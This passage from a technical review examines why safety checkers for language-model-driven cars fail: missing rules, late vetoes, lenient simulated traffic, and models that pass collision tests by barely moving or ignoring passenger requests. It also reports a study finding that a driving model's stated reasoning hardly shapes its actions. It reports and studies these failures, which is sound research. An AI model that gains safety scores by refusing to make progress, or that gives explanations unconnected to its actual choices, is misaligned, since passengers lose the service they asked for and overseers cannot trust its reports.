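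A set-based prediction would include the person's step into the road. But if the car had to have stopped by the time the person could reach its path, it could drive past at no more than 2.7 m/s (about 10 km/h), and it would have to slow down like this for everyone standing near the curb. SanDRA's set-based variants had no collisions but often braked abruptly. Predicting a single expected path lets the car drive normally but misses sudden changes.

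SanDRA's standard of legal safety does not cover violations by other road users, such as an oncoming driver who swerves across the center line.

A checker that guarded against every possible swerve by an oncoming car would make ordinary two-lane roads unusable. Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 m/s each, with 1 m between their sides as they pass. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the oncoming car could close that gap in 0.7 seconds, while the distance between the cars shrinks by 28 m. Once they are within 28 m of each other, no maneuver by the ego vehicle could rule out a collision. Human drivers take this risk every time they meet oncoming traffic. A checker has to permit it too, so its guarantee can only hold when other traffic mostly follows the rules.

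Qiu and Schotten take a middle course by showing the language model a few bad futures next to the normal one. In their tests, GPT-5.4 mini still picked a normal future 97% of the time with an ordinary prompt. When the prompt told it to treat all futures as equal evidence, it picked a bad one 87% of the time, and the average speed fell from 76.3 to 72.8 km/h. There were no collisions under either prompt, so it is unknown whether the extra caution made the car safer. Picking a bad future also may not change the maneuver, since the normal and bad futures can start with the same action.

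### Rules nobody wrote down

In Sun and colleagues' system, the cost of a rollout depends on distance to other road users and position in the lane. Suppose the car approaches a stop sign on an empty road and the LLM picks "normal behavior". The program simulates keeping speed, slowing down, braking hard and stopping. If the car stays in its lane, all four rollouts have a cost of zero, so the cost does not favor stopping.

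The results fit this weakness. Adding the world model raised stop-sign violations from 0.01 to 0.09 per route, or from about 10 to 90 over the 1,000 trips. The car also completed 80% of its route on average instead of 61%, so it probably met more stop signs. But if violations had grown only in proportion to distance, the rate would have risen to about 0.013. The extra distance can explain the rest of the increase only if most of the stop signs were late in the routes.

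The missing rule may not fully explain the rise in stop-sign violations. The cost does not cover red lights either, yet red-light violations fell from 0.03 to 0.01 per route. The car's driving style may have mattered more. Without the world model, the car braked hard about 207 times per route, so it may have stopped at some signs by accident. With the world model, it drove more smoothly and may have rolled through them. Sun and colleagues list several measures that improved with the world model but do not discuss the rise in stop-sign violations.

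The world model's input includes the distance to the stop line and the state of the traffic light, but the printed cost formula uses neither. The data is already available, so a penalty for crossing the line would be easy to add. Even then, all three variants might run the sign if the LLM picks "speed up", so the penalty would not always be enough.

A rule may also check only part of the path. In AutoAgent0's main set-up, the drivable-area and lane tests check only the end of the path. A path that cuts across a sidewalk and ends in the middle of a lane therefore gets full marks on both tests, as long as the car is not predicted to hit anything.

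Missing rules matter most in the rare situations that are the main argument for using a language model. For example, when a police officer waves traffic to a halt, the model may understand the signal and propose to stop. But if it proposes to drive on, a checker without a rule for hand signals will approve the proposal. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their checker, which cannot respond to a hazard missing from its list of facts.

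Engineers can keep adding rules, but each new rule can block sensible maneuvers or conflict with another rule. In SanDRA's intersection case, for example, the rules on following distance and abrupt braking conflicted.

### Safe driving that gets nowhere

A car that barely moves will pass nearly every test for collisions. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, the November 2025 study with the strict time-to-collision prompt, has the clearest evidence of this. It compares two small language models with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with 100 runs in each of three highway-env settings. The table converts the paper's speed scores, which range from 0 (20 m/s) to 1 (30 m/s), to average speeds.

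| Setting and driver | Runs without a collision | Lane changes per run | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained agent | 89% | 4.47 | 26.8 m/s |
| Highway, Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.06 | 22.3 m/s |
| Highway, Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0 | 20.7 m/s |
| Highway-fast, trained agent | 79% | 3.61 | 26.4 m/s |
| Highway-fast, Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| Highway-fast, Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0 | 20.5 m/s |
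| Merge, trained agent | 73% | 1.07 | 27.4 m/s |
| Merge, Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.01 | 25.6 m/s |
| Merge, Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0 | 21.4 m/s |

Gemma had the highest success rate in every setting and never changed lanes. The difference in speed was smaller than the raw scores imply. On highway-fast, Gemma scored 0.05 and the trained agent scored 0.64, but Gemma drove only about 22% slower.

The prompt set a target speed of about 30 m/s when safe, but it also put safety first and allowed slowing down when unsure, so some of this caution was consistent with the instructions. The models did not follow other parts of the prompt. In one test case, the time to collision was 1 second in the current lane and 4 seconds in the right lane. The instruction for such a situation was to prefer the safer lane, but both models slowed down instead.

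Making these models drive faster would not necessarily help. The fastest language-model result, Qwen's 25.6 m/s in the merging test, had by far the lowest success rate. The trained agent showed a similar trade-off, as more training raised its highway success rate from 63% to 89% but lowered its average speed from 28.3 to 26.8 m/s.

Qiu and Schotten report a more extreme case. When Llama-3.2-3B drove directly, it had no collisions in ten runs and answered in 0.28 seconds, the fastest of the models tested this way. But it averaged only 9.5 km/h on a simulated highway, covering about 53 m in each 20-second run. On a real highway, a car coming from behind at 100 km/h would approach it at 25 m/s. Qiu and Schotten mark any result below 30 km/h as evidence against using the system on a road.

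The full system of Sun and colleagues did not drive this slowly. It collided on just 0.2% of its trips, but it reached its destination on only 51.1%.

A checker can test for progress as well as safety, but if it combines both into one score, a dangerous plan can still score well by being fast. A separate limit on how long the car may stand still avoids this. AutoAgent0 has a guard of this kind, but its recovery maneuvers led to more collisions than braking alone. In tight spaces, the system often found no maneuver that passed the check, so the car avoided a collision but then stayed where it was.

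### Safe, but not what the passenger asked for

SanDRA puts the passenger's command in the prompt, but its checker has no formula for the command. In the intersection case, the checker would have approved slowing down even if the faster driving the passenger wanted had been safe.

A single test cannot show whether a car follows instructions, because the car might have done the same thing without them. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each system two conflicting instructions in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight, both of which are possible and safe. The systems tested were vision-language-action models, which turn images and text directly into driving. They had no separate checker like SanDRA's.

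In one reconstructed real scene, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 was instructed to stay in its lane in one run and move to the left lane in the other. It received a driving score of 100 both times but did not change lanes when instructed to. Over all 30 pairs of instructions in the reconstructed scenes, it had a 100% safety rate and an average driving score of 97, but it never completed both instructions of a pair.

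In CARLA, 93.2% of the successful runs had no successful partner, meaning that the same system failed the opposite instruction. This mostly reflects how rarely the systems succeeded, so it does not prove that the models ignore language. The six main systems completed 118 of 2,304 runs, about 5%. If each system's successes had fallen at random, about 91% of them would still have had no successful partner.

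Other results from the study are stronger evidence:

- LMDrive completed 14 instructions in all three wordings that the researchers tried, but never completed the opposite instruction. In those scenes, it was probably just doing what it would have done anyway.
- On 441 pairs of instructions for recorded scenes, the two reference paths were 3.96 m apart on average. Each of four models' own paths for the two instructions differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 m on average.

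At least one model, Alpamayo 1.5, did respond to the passenger's requests. Under looser criteria, it completed 42% of the instructions in CARLA and both instructions in 31% of the pairs. It may often have started what the passenger asked for without finishing it.

The models also did badly when a request was unsafe. LMDrive avoided danger in five of six such cases but gave the right response in only two, both of them refusals. None of the six main systems succeeded in any of the 24 trials that required a safe alternative instead of a refusal.

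A program could also check whether the car followed an instruction. You et al. do this for their benchmark by turning each request into exact conditions. "Park in space B204", for example, requires the car to be inside the space, at a valid angle and nearly stationary for a set time. A benchmark's designers know the requests in advance, but in a real car, software would have to turn each new sentence into conditions. If it misunderstood the passenger, the checker would enforce the wrong request.

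### Stated reasons that do not steer the car

A model can also propose a safe maneuver with an explanation that had little to do with its choice. Suppose it brakes in response to the brake lights of the car ahead, but its explanation cites a pedestrian. The maneuver passes the check and the explanation sounds right, but the model may not brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests this on the driving model AutoVLA by changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. On two data sets, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler text changed the model's action more than most edits to what the reasoning said about driving. AutoVLA's actions therefore depend more on having some reasoning text than on most of what it says.

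Jain and colleagues tried to make the connection explicit. They left a conventional driving network unchanged, had their VLM list facts about the scene, and used a program to remove any path that contradicted those facts. For example, the program rejects a path that crosses the stop line at a red light or passes within half a meter of a listed road user. Every change to the car's path then has a reason that a person can look up.

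These reasons were often wrong. The program changed the path in 1,221 frames of a difficult test set, and a simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them.

The check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts were responsible, the researchers also switched to the network's next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the gain may have come from changing the path rather than from the facts. When exact facts replaced the VLM's, the check beat a matching control by 3.6 points, a difference clearly above zero. Correct facts therefore seem to help, but the VLM's facts may not be accurate enough.

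Giving the facts to a learned component did not solve the problem either. A network that ranked the possible paths changed its choice in more than a third of the frames when the researchers removed the facts, so it was using them. But it scored no better with the facts than without, and its chosen path agreed with them only about half the time.

This kind of check is most useful for investigating decisions afterward. It can also make the car too cautious. In a stronger version of the system, capping the car's travel distance at the free distance in the VLM's output lowered the score on ordinary scenes from 90.2 to 88.2.

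### Vetoes that come too late

A checker can correctly approve every step under its own rule, and the car can still crash. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary truck 60 m ahead and has no room to swerve. It can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 m to stop. Once per second, the model proposes to maintain speed, and the checker looks one second ahead.

| Distance to the truck | Result of the check | Can the car still stop? |
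|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 40 m left after one second: approved | yes |
| 40 m | 20 m left after one second: approved | yes, if it brakes now |
| 20 m | collision within one second: vetoed | no |

The approval at 40 m causes the collision, although nothing goes wrong during the one second that the checker evaluates. By the time the checker vetoes an action, the car will hit the truck at 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) even with full braking.

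A longer horizon only moves the problem further away. With a guaranteed fallback, the checker tests both whether the car would collide in the next second and whether it could still stop after that second. At 60 m from the obstacle, keeping speed for one second and then braking takes 20 + 33.3 = 53.3 m, so the checker approves the maneuver and stores the braking plan. At 40 m, the same maneuver would take more room than the car has, so the checker vetoes it. The car then carries out the stored plan and stops with 6.7 m to spare.

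Pek and Althoff's scheme works on this principle. Ordinary emergency braking, such as AutoAgent0's, is weaker because it has not been checked in advance, so it may start too late or without enough room to stop.

Filtering out false alarms can also delay a veto. *AutoAgent0* describes a different monitor that slowed the car when the driving network seemed uncertain, but only after three warnings in a row. In one run with a pedestrian in the lane, the warnings did not reach three in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian. The monitor also had the lowest success rate of the methods compared, at 46.3% of 160 routes.

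Requiring a guaranteed fallback makes the car keep larger gaps, which other drivers may move into. If someone cuts in closer than the assumptions allow, the car may again have no safe action, even though no earlier approval was wrong.

### Traffic that makes room

In highway-env, the drivers behind the ego vehicle react instantly when it cuts in front of them. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into a lane at 20 m/s, 20 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. A driver who brakes immediately needs to slow at only 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react uses up 15 m of the gap before braking and then needs 10 m/s², which is harder than many cars can brake. The simulator could therefore record a lane change as safe when it would have caused a crash on a real road.

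Simulated traffic can also reward excessive caution. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, the faster cars drove away from the slow ego vehicle, leaving almost nothing for it to collide with. The paper warns that this may have inflated the success rates of the slowest models.

A test also cannot show which parts of a system matter if the traffic is too easy. Qiu and Schotten tested their system with GPT-5.4 mini under 20 settings, varying the futures shown to the model, how long the car could reuse a forecast and how quickly the program discarded one. The car did not collide under any setting. The researchers list simplified traffic and perfect perception as limits of the study.

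When a test replays recorded traffic, the other cars never make room for the ego vehicle, so a reasonable merge can end in a collision that a real driver would have prevented.

Harder tests are a partial remedy. On Fail2Drive, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 74.0% of the ordinary routes but only 52.7% of the matching routes with an unfamiliar hazard. With AutoAgent0, the rates were 85.7% and 81.0%. Testing on the ordinary routes alone would have shown a gap of 11.7 percentage points between the two, compared with 28.3 on the routes with unfamiliar hazards. But these hazards include animals and a wall painted to look like a road, so they do not specifically test how a system handles distracted or aggressive drivers.

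Researchers could program other drivers to react slowly, brake late and change lanes suddenly. Some collisions would then be unavoidable, and researchers would have to distinguish these from collisions caused by the ego vehicle's mistakes. The results would also depend on how often the other drivers misbehave, so that rate should match real traffic as closely as possible.

### The gaps and their partial remedies

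| Gap | Example | Partial remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen object | The sensors miss a parked motorcycle | Separate sensors for the checker; treat doubtful objects as real | More hardware and needless braking |
| Wrong prediction | A pedestrian steps off the curb | Check a set of possible movements | Slow driving; still no protection from some illegal behavior |
| Missing rule | The car runs a stop sign on an empty road | Add the rule and check the whole path | More vetoes and conflicts between rules |
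| Useless driving | The car does 9.5 km/h on a highway | Test progress separately and limit standing time | More collisions when the car tries to get moving |
| Ignored request | The car stays in its lane when told to change | Turn the request into conditions and check them | The software may misunderstand the passenger |
| Misleading reason | The model names a pedestrian but reacts to the car ahead | Require a checkable fact for each change | The facts may be wrong, and the car may become too cautious |
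| Late veto | The check approves driving on until the car can no longer stop | Verify a way to stop before each approval | Larger gaps and slower driving |
| Polite traffic | The car behind brakes instantly for a bad lane change | Add slow and aggressive drivers to the simulation | Unavoidable crashes and results that depend on the designers' choices |
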